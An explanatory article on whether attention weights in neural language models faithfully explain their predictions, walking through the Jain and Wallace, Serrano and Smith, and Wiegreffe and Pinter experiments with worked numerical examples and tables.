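# Whether attention weights explain what a model does, and what this means for transparency claims about large AI systems

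## What are attention weights, and why were they read as explanations?

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the visits in a medical record. At each step it gives every position in the input a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, and the network mixes information from the positions in those proportions. The weights differ from one input to the next, and anyone with access to the model can inspect them. Researchers soon began to display them as coloured highlighting over the text, called an attention map, and to interpret the darkest words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that interpretation and rejected it for most of the models they studied. This started a dispute that continues today, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and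 the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the use of attention weights as evidence about a model as contested.

### Scores, softmax, weighted sum

A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). An encoder then converts these into hidden states, one vector per position. In the models of the 2019 dispute, the encoder was usually a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A bidirectional network reads the text in both directions and joins the two results, so the hidden state at a given word also reflects its neighbours and, in principle, the entire text. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), the paper from which most accounts date modern attention, states that each hidden state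 contains "information about the whole input sequence", with a strong focus on the words nearby.

Attention works on these hidden states. A small scoring function compares each hidden state hᵢ with a query, a vector that stands for what the model needs at that step (in question answering, for instance, the encoded question), and returns a score eᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

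αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. The model then adds up the hidden states in those proportions to get a single vector, often called the context vector:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

Suppose the scores for the three-word review "the film dragged" are 2 for "film", 1 for "dragged" and 0 for "the". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real hidden states have hundreds of entries, but suppose each has only one, with values of 0.5 for "film", −3 for "dragged" and 0 for "the". The weighted sum is about −0.4. If the next layer treats anything below zero as a bad review, the output is "negative".

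Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0, so a weight measures how a position scored relative to the others. The weights must sum to one even when no word matters much, and none can be negative.

### One attention layer, or thousands of heads

Jain and Wallace's main models consisted of a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one attention layer, and a classifier that receives only the context vector. They trained these models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, spot reports of drug side effects in tweets, recognise diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, and answer questions about news stories, among other tasks. Each prediction comes with one attention map. For one negative review, the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and the map showed a heavy weight on "waste",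 from the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the prediction.

Large language models descend from a different design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built without any recurrence. Here every position produces three vectors by multiplying its current vector by learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's length dₖ to keep the numbers manageable. Softmax turns the scores into weights as before, and the weights then mix the values:

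Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each layer runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel and works on the output of the layer below. A residual connection also carries each position's own vector around the attention step, and a small network then transforms the result. The original translation model had six encoder layers with one attention step each and six decoder layers with two. Each step had eight heads, for a total of 144.

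Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) examines, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. Each position can attend to itself and every earlier position, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about half a million weights per head and more than 2.5 billion overall. There is no single attention map to look at, so anyone inspecting the weights has to pick a layer, a head and a position, or average over them, and different choices can give different results.

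*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) classifies 27 model releases from 2026 and finds that 17 combine different mechanisms within one model. In Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, three of every four layers combine the earlier text into a running state, much as a recurrent network does, so these layers keep no list of separate tokens to put weights on. All eleven high-performing open-weight models (models with public parameters) in the paper's comparison can still look up individual tokens in some way, so they still have attention maps, but in some of them the map covers only a minority of the layers.

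### Why the weights looked like reasons

Attention was introduced to improve machine translation. Earlier neural translators squeezed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Adding attention raised the score of Bahdanau and colleagues' model from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The attention weights could also be plotted as a grid of English against French words. The grid showed the model matching "Area" with "zone" at the start of "European Economic Area", then moving back through the other two words, as French word order requires. When the model wrote the "l'" of "l'homme", it drew on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun. The researchers took the grid to show which source positions counted as more important for each translated word.

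Translation is one of the most favorable cases for reading attention as explanation, because source and target words correspond and a bilingual reader can check the match. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The rest of their sentence limits the claim to tasks with an alignment between inputs and outputs, or at least names these as the cases where it clearly holds. Jain and Wallace quote only the first half to summarize what the field believed, which is a little unfair to Li and his co-authors but probably an accurate summary of the field. People also used attention weights to highlight words in the input of sentiment classifiers, even though a classifier gives one label to a whole text and so there is no alignment to check.

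Attention weights are appealing as explanations because they look like percentages, need no extra computation, and come from inside the model rather than from a separate program that approximates its behaviour. Vaswani and colleagues listed more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of their design. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, went further and called each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Their claim, like Bahdanau's before it, concerns the vector at a position, but an attention map highlights the word.

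Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a medical model, *RETAIN*, so that its attention weights could help explain its predictions. It predicts heart failure from records of past visits to the doctor, and they drew on a dataset of about 264,000 patients. Because recurrent hidden states make interpretation harder, they used a simple linear map to encode each visit, so that the visit's vector holds nothing from other visits. Recurrent networks, run backwards in time, are used only to produce the weights, which are a single number α for each visit and a vector β that scales each coordinate of the visit's encoding. The contribution of one medical code to the prediction is a product of α, the scaled encoding of that code, the output layer's parameters and the input value. Choi and colleagues took the visits with the largest α to be the influential ones, but added that α alone does not show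 why a visit mattered.

This barely reduced accuracy. RETAIN scored 0.8705 on AUC (a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression. For one patient with early skin complaints and later heart trouble, the skin codes contributed little to the prediction, as the researchers had expected. Reversing the order of the patient's visits cut the predicted risk from about 25% to 9%. However, the contribution formula holds α and β fixed, although the model computes both from the same medical codes, so it leaves out any effect a code has by changing the weights.

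De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used attention in an audit. They collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers, one of them a recurrent network with attention, to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. Then they deleted first names, pronouns and titles, and found that the classifiers still treated men and women differently. Much of the evidence for this does not involve attention. For some occupations, the share of people whom a classifier labelled correctly still differed a good deal between men and women.

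De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention weights to find which words were acting as proxies for gender. They wrote that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive", and illustrated this with a biography of Bill Gates in which "software" and "architect" have very large weights and the prediction is software engineer. To find the proxies, they trained a second network to predict gender from biographies without explicit gender markers, which it did correctly 68.2% of the time, and added up its attention weights for each word. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the largest totals. The occupation classifier also put more weight on "women" once the explicit markers were removed, and the auditors took this to suggest that it was using such words as proxies. An engineer who trusted the finding might delete "women" as well. Whether that would reduce the bias depends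 on whether large attention weights do indicate the most predictive words.

People still read attention weights as explanations. The review *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* reports that attention was the dominant method for sequential data across the 62 studies in a meta-analysis of explanation methods for clinical decision support. Another medical review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warns that the clinical literature commonly confuses attention weights with importance scores. It gives the example of an anaesthetist who sees a high weight on one moment of a brain recording and infers that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia.

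### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are mixed up in these examples. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without being the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the difference matters with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. The explanation might highlight past convictions when the score actually depended on the defendant's address. A garbled explanation would make the judge suspicious, but a convincing one removes the doubt that might have led someone to catch the error. This is presumably why they say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be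 the worst outcome.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily an accurate one either. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but every highlight would misreport what the model relied on.

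By this standard, the early evidence for attention was mostly evidence of plausibility. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, and the highlighted words in the Gates biography are the ones a person would pick. The model may work the way people expect, but this agreement doesn't establish that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation. They also name attention as a method that researchers had assumed was inherently interpretable, and insist that such claims need checking like any other.

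### Two other ways to score a word

Checking whether attention weights explain a model's output requires another measure of how much each word mattered. Methods that score each part of an input by its importance to the output are called feature attribution methods, and two of them recur throughout the dispute.

The first uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers, scoring each pixel by how much a small change to it would shift the score of the predicted class. A word can't be changed slightly, so for text the calculation uses the numbers that encode the word. Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of the gradient and held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so their score measures how sensitive the output is to a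 word when those weights can't change.

Leave-one-out importance, which is cruder and easier to grasp, measures how far the output moves when we delete a word and run the model again. Jain and Wallace measured the movement as half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. If deleting a word moves a classifier from 90% negative and 10% positive to 60% and 40%, the word scores 0.3. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had earlier used a signed version, which records whether a deletion hurts or helps the correct answer. In the strongly positive film verdict "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", deleting "bonehead" made their model more accurate, so the word got a negative score. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word hurts the correct answer.

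Both measures have limits. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either one may change nothing, even though the two together decided the verdict. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes and can miss the effect of large ones. Jain and Wallace concede that such measures are insufficient on their own for interpreting a network. But each measure has a definite meaning. A leave-one-out score, for example, by definition measures how the output changes when a word is removed.

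An attention weight, by contrast, is the factor by which the model multiplies one vector before adding it to others, so it is certainly part of the computation. In the three-word review, "film" had the largest weight, 0.67, yet its hidden state pulled the sum upwards, towards a good review. Deleting "dragged", which had a weight of 0.24, and running softmax over the two remaining scores raises the sum to about +0.4 and flips the verdict, whereas deleting "film" only makes the verdict more negative. The example also favours the explanatory reading by assuming that each hidden state represents a single word. In a recurrent encoder, the state at "film" could already contain some information about "dragged", and deleting one word would change the states and scores of the others. The dispute is about whether a large weight on a word means that the output depended on that word.

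## What happened when attention weights were changed or removed?

A direct way to test whether an output depended on a heavily weighted word is to change the attention weights in a trained model and see whether the output changes. Two pairs of researchers did this independently in 2019. Jain and Wallace presented their results in June, and Serrano and Smith reported theirs in July in *Is Attention Interpretable?* Both pairs used small models trained for a single task, usually a recurrent encoder with one or two attention layers on top, so their numbers apply to the models of that time.

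Jain and Wallace tested two things they expected of attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction, and found that neither held consistently. The weights should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word mattered. Moving the weights to different words should also change the prediction, since otherwise a map highlighting those other words would explain the same output just as well.

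The tests used twelve datasets. Some contained film reviews, tweets about drugs, diabetes records or questions about news stories. In others, the models had to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, business news from world news, or chronic from acute anaemia. Three came from bAbI, a collection of artificial puzzles about who went where. The last, SNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranged from 8 words in the easiest puzzle dataset to 2,188 in the anaemia records.

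Jain and Wallace's main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. For comparison, they also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word on its own. Its hidden state for "waste" contains nothing from the neighbouring words, so a weight on that state is a weight on that word alone.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared two rankings of the same words using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If ranking by attention gives "waste", "time", "movie", "the", and ranking by gradients swaps the first two, then five of the six pairs are in the same order and tau is (5 −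 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The table gives average correlations between attention weights and the two other measures for seven of the datasets. A range means the average differed between classes.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
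| News questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

Across all twelve datasets, the average correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the two rankings agree on 54% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.47 they agree on about 74%, and at 0.84 on 92%.

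In their abstract, Jain and Wallace wrote that attention weights are "frequently uncorrelated" with gradient measures. This is a bit stronger than their data support. Every average correlation was positive, and in the medical records the correlation was statistically significant for every document. Elsewhere in the paper they say the weights agree "only weakly and inconsistently", which seems right.

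"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that any threshold for a strong enough correlation is subjective. But gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average, except on the sentence pairs. Attention also agreed with these measures much more closely when the same mechanism was used with the averaging encoder. The paper suggests that the recurrent encoder was probably responsible for the weaker agreement, because it computes attention weights from hidden states that any word may have influenced, while the attention map displays those weights over the original words.

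Kendall's tau counts a pair of irrelevant words as much as a pair of decisive ones, a weakness Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Most words in a 2,000-word discharge summary have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and their ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores too. That is a fair reply, but attention and gradients could still agree on the top few words and disagree about the rest.

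*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead of Kendall's tau because Pearson compares the sizes of the scores, so a few large values dominate. On the long film reviews, attention and gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 in the paper's recurrent model. The two scales differ (for normally distributed data, a tau of 0.37 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.55), and so did the models, but 0.80 is hard to describe as weak. The correlation was only 0.16 on a bAbI task and 0.19 on pairs of possibly duplicate questions. How closely attention appears to agree with gradients therefore depends a good deal on both the statistic and the task.

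A deeper objection is that nobody knew whether the other measures were faithful either. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not "ground truth". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) goes further and concludes that neither a correlation between measures nor the lack of one is informative about faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) named this kind of comparison "agreement as evaluation" and tested whether it generalises to transformers and newer attribution methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reported that attribution methods correlate poorly with one another, especially in a transformer, and questioned the requirement that attention agree with them.

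This criticism weakens the original result less than it may seem to, because in Jain and Wallace's recurrent models the gradient and leave-one-out rankings mostly agreed with each other, and the attention rankings differed from both. But the criticism is a good reason not to apply the same test to transformers.

### Shuffling the weights

The second expectation was that different weights should give different predictions. Jain and Wallace first tested this with the simplest change, shuffling the weights. For each text, they computed the hidden states and attention weights once, then shuffled the weights across positions 100 times, recomputing only the last step each time. They recorded the median change in the output.

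They measured this change by total variation distance, which they also used for leave-one-out scores. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is the change in the probability of "yes". The distance ranges from 0, when the two outputs are identical, to 1, when they give no probability to any of the same answers.

In many texts, one word had a very large attention weight, but shuffling the weights still made little difference to the model's output. For a review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in output was 0.006. The model gave almost the same answer when a random word had the largest weight instead of "waste".

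The diabetes records were an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply once the model stops attending to them. Records of patients without diabetes presumably contain no such words.

These positive cases also show that Kendall's tau can reveal little about a long text. Attention behaved much more like an explanation in them than in the negative cases, yet its average correlation with gradients was lower (0.38 versus 0.47). The average summary has 1,858 words, so whether the one decisive word is ranked first barely affects the statistic.

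### Why shuffling can change nothing

The arithmetic of these models explains how a large weight can have so little effect. The final layer multiplies the context vector c by a vector of parameters θ to get a score, and a yes-or-no classifier turns the score z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since c is the weighted sum of the hidden states,

z = θ·c = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ·hᵢ) = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ = θ·hᵢ is the score that the model would give if all the attention were on position i. Call this the push of that hidden state. The final score is a weighted average of the pushes, so it can never lie outside their range, whatever the weights are.

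Suppose a text has three words whose hidden states push the model's score by 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and the score is the average of these pushes, weighted by attention. Every possible attention map gives a score between 1.9 and 2.1, and therefore a probability between 0.870 and 0.891, so shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction. Now suppose the pushes are 4, 0 and 0 and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 3.2 and the probability is 0.96. Swapping the first two weights lowers the score to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. Both texts could have the same attention map, with 0.8 on the first word, but moving that weight to another word would substantially change the prediction only for the second text.

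Recurrent encoders tend to produce hidden states that point in similar directions. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosines of the angles between each hidden state in a text and the mean of those states, which gives 1 if they all point the same way. Across 14 datasets, the LSTM's hidden states averaged between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors in the same space, as one would expect if each state summarizes the surrounding text and not just its own word.

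To test whether similar hidden states were the cause, Mohankumar and colleagues trained the same kind of model with a penalty for that similarity. The penalty cut the similarity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy stayed about the same on most datasets, though it fell from 63% to 58% on the news questions. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs considerably. So at least part of Jain and Wallace's result comes from the encoder, and training can alter it.

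Shuffling the weights can leave the prediction almost unchanged even when the pushes differ. If they are 8, 5 and 5, every attention map gives a probability above 0.99, because the function flattens out at high scores. When a model is very confident, its result on the shuffling test therefore depends partly on that confidence. The prediction of 0.01 for the "waste of time" review was a confident one.

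Diabetes was not the only dataset on which changing the attention weights had a large effect. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the weights and measured the loss in accuracy. On four datasets where the model classifies a single text, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. On six datasets with two texts, such as a question and a passage, it fell by 28 to 69 points. The six included SNLI, the news questions and the bAbI puzzles, all of which Jain and Wallace had used.

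Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts. In single-text tasks, they argue, the weights act only as a gate, which the model computes from the same text it filters. Much of this difference comes from the design of the models. In their two-text models, as in Jain and Wallace's, the second text affects only the attention scores, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states. The second text can therefore influence the answer only through the weights, and shuffling them disrupts that influence. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 34.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This drop proves that the weights carry information the model needs, but not that the word with the largest weight is the reason for the answer.

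For film reviews, annotators judged the three most heavily weighted words relevant to the prediction in 84% of the original attention maps and 12% of the shuffled ones. After shuffling, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, but it answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly. The original film-review maps were therefore mostly plausible, but the model didn't need them to classify most reviews correctly.

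When the same researchers shuffled attention weights in BERT, a transformer from Google, performance dropped substantially on single texts as well. Jain and Wallace's shuffling result is thus specific to models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder.

### Searching for a very different map

Random shuffling shows the typical effect of changing attention weights. Jain and Wallace also looked for the attention map that differs most from the original while leaving the output almost unchanged. They called such maps adversarial.

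They measured how different two maps were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, they averaged the two maps position by position, measured how far each map was from that average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took the mean of the two results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a map α from an average m is Σᵢ αᵢ ln(αᵢ/mᵢ). Identical maps score 0. Two maps that put their weight on entirely different words score ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for texts of any length. The maps (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the example above score 0.31.

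For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search for several attention maps at once, each as far as possible from the original and from the others. The search heavily penalised maps that changed the model's output by a total variation distance of more than 0.01 for text classification or 0.05 for question answering. They kept the model's parameters and hidden states fixed, then recorded the largest divergence from the original map among the maps that stayed within the limit.

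"Attention is not Explanation" searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the model's prediction almost unchanged. For many texts, the difference between the two sets of weights, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, came close to its maximum of 0.69. In a film review containing the phrase "waste of time", the new weights favored "was" instead of "waste", and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01. The paper points out that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Texts with one dominant weight were only slightly more resistant to the search. When the task was to identify diabetes from patient records, positive cases resisted the search but negative ones did not.

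The three-word example behaves the same way. With pushes of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, moving all the attention to the second word changes the probability by less than 0.01, although the new map has a divergence of 0.53 from the original. With pushes of 4, 0 and 0, any map within the limit must keep between 0.74 and 0.88 of the weight on the first word, so the search finds no map that is very different from the original.

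One of their bAbI examples is often repeated, for instance in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention map highlights "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. The adversarial map highlights it in the sentence about John instead, and the output changes by only 0.003. This example is weaker than it looks, because both people went to the same place and a model that picks up "garden" from either sentence gives the right answer. The small change in output is therefore unsurprising, but someone reading the adversarial map would think that the model had confused Sandra with John.

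The search shows that other maps exist. Jain and Wallace conclude that one therefore can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to the input in a particular way. They add two reservations. The model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Also, a text may contain several good reasons for one verdict, so two different maps could both be partly right, although Jain and Wallace would prefer a model that highlights all the reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter soon developed the first reservation into an objection. As Chaszczewicz recounts, they argued that altering the weights one text at a time does not produce a model that would generate such maps.

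### Erasing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the output, leaving out the earlier stage in which the encoder turns words into those hidden states. If the weights can't rank the hidden states correctly, they are unlikely to rank the words correctly.

The researchers ran the model once as normal, then erased one or more attention weights by setting them to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1 again, and reran the final layer. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Without this rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

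They used four large datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers in ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp with five or ten possible ratings. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences. They tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they erased whole sentences.

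At first, attention weights did fairly well at indicating which items mattered to the output. Erasing the item with the largest weight almost always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, a big gap.

Decisions were harder to change than probabilities. In the hierarchical recurrent models, 84% to 90% of documents kept the same predicted class whether the sentence with the most attention or a random one was erased. In 8% to 12%, only erasing the top sentence changed the class, and in about 1% to 3%, only erasing the random one did. So when a single sentence was decisive, it was usually the one with the most attention, but erasing that sentence left most decisions unchanged.

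Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the documents repeat information, which would not be a flaw in attention. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. The researchers were still surprised, because these documents typically had ten sentences or fewer.

To account for repetition, the researchers erased items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. Trying every combination to find the smallest set that changed the decision would have been far too slow, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random one, one based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight.

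For 10 of the 16 models with encoders, erasing attention weights in order of their gradients changed the decision in most documents with fewer erasures than erasing them in order of size. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the size order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often reduced the number of erasures slightly further. Ordering by size usually took fewer erasures than a random order.

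This may be because attention weights leave out push. By the formula for the score, ranking by this gradient is the same as ranking by push in a two-class model with a linear final layer. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and pushes of 0.2, 3 and −1. The score is 0.8, so the model predicts "positive". After each erasure, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Erasing the first sentence, which has the most attention, raises the score to 1.4. Erasing the second instead lowers it to −0.14 and flips the decision. Erasing in gradient order starts with the second sentence and flips the decision after one erasure, while erasing in attention order takes two.

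In an additional test in their appendix, removing only the item that attention ranked first changed the decision more often than removing only the item that the gradient ranked first in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient ranking was better at finding a group of items sufficient to change the decision, but attention was often better at finding the single most important item, which is what people look for when they read an attention map for its most heavily weighted word.

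Serrano and Smith were also struck by how many attention weights they had to erase to change a model's decision. In models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, they often had to erase many of the tiny weights too. When they followed some rankings, the decision on at least half of the documents stayed the same until nearly all the weights were gone. They doubt that a list of hundreds of words would be very useful as an explanation, even if it were the shortest one possible. Tomsett and colleagues later found that several popular metrics of faithfulness often rank the same explanation methods differently, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises against treating any single metric as authoritative.

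### How far the encoder mixes the words

Serrano and Smith also varied how much context each hidden state takes in before attention. Their recurrent encoders could spread information over the entire document. Convolutional encoders combined each word with only its two neighbours on either side. A third group of models had no encoder, so attention worked directly on individual word vectors.

Decisions changed after far fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, at least in models with a single attention layer. With no encoder, even fewer erasures were needed, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed much more closely with gradients when the model used an averaging encoder. In both studies, attention weights were a more reliable guide to which words mattered when the encoder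 mixed the words less.

The results for models without encoders call for some caution, because random erasure also changed their decisions quickly, which suggests that those decisions were simply more fragile. Removing the recurrent encoder also lowered accuracy by between 3 and 6 percentage points in the models with one attention layer. The drop was much larger for question answering. In Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments, a model without context solved 42% of the easiest bAbI puzzles, compared with 99% for the LSTM. The encoder blurs the attention map, but it also lets the model connect "Sandra" with "garden".

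Serrano and Smith drew a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's title. They wrote that attention "noisily predicts" how important an item is but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They also acknowledged limits to their tests. Counting how often erasing items changes a model's decision makes sense with five or ten classes, but in translation or language modelling almost any erasure might change the next word. Their definition of importance covered only the class the model chose, so an item that pushed strongly towards another class would not count. Ranking items by gradients often did better than ranking them by attention, but they did not treat it as the correct ranking. They did not examine lower attention layers or the multi-headed attention of transformers, which they thought might behave differently.

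## Does a second attention map with the same output discredit the first?

For many texts, Jain and Wallace found a second attention map that highlighted different words and led to almost the same output. Their argument from these alternatives runs as follows:

1. An attention map faithfully explains an output only if a very different map would have led to a different output.
2. For many texts, a very different map leads to almost the same output while everything else in the model stays fixed.
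3. For those texts, therefore, the original map does not faithfully explain the output.

The search for alternative maps supports the second premise, but the first is an assumption about explanations. Jain and Wallace defend it by saying that two maps with the same output explain it equally well, even though they highlight different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative maps, and that an output can have more than one explanation.

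Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their criticism as a blog post. Jain and Wallace joined the online discussion, then replied publicly with a revised version of their paper. In it they thank both critics and concede that the substituted weights may be unlikely and that a prediction may have several explanations. They kept their title and conclusion but describe the experiments as measuring how far a particular map "uniquely induces an output", which is a narrower claim than the title. A year later the four co-wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020).

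### Trained weights and rival explanations

A model computes its attention weights with a layer trained together with the encoder and the classifier. Jain and Wallace disconnected that layer and put in their own weights, one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this removes what made attention look explanatory, which is that the model had learned to attend to those words. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites a harsher version of this objection from Ju and colleagues, who hold that a model with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model.

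The text-by-text search also has few constraints. These classifiers reduce a text to one score, the attention-weighted average of the words' pushes. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so the search can set 179 non-negative weights, which only have to sum to 1 and give roughly the original score. Unless a few words push much harder than the rest, a vast number of maps meet both conditions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore think it "no surprise" that the search succeeded.

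Their other objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Suppose someone pays a bill from a savings account when their current account also held enough money. The payment still came from savings. Similarly, an attention map could correctly record which hidden states the model drew on, even if drawing on others would have given the same answer. But someone told that a review was judged negative because of the word "waste" will usually assume that the verdict depended on that word, and the second map is evidence against that assumption.

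### Does the model need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests, using Jain and Wallace's recurrent encoder and six of their yes-or-no classification tasks. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

In the simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model whose attention weights were all equal. F1 hardly changed on two tasks, going from 0.964 to 0.960 for business against world news (the AG News dataset) and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey against baseball. It fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on single sentences from film reviews, from 0.902 to 0.879 on long film reviews (IMDb), from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia records and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the hockey and news datasets.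 If a model doesn't need attention, showing that its attention weights are easy to change is little evidence about attention in general.

This test shows whether a task needs attention, not whether a particular trained model uses it. Vashishth and colleagues separated the two by making the weights equal either from the start of training or only after it. On the long film reviews, a model trained with equal weights lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, but a model trained with ordinary attention lost 6.3 points when they equalised its weights. So an encoder can learn to work without attention, but a model trained with attention relies on it to some extent. On AG News the losses were 0.1 and 0.7 points, which supports the decision to drop that dataset.

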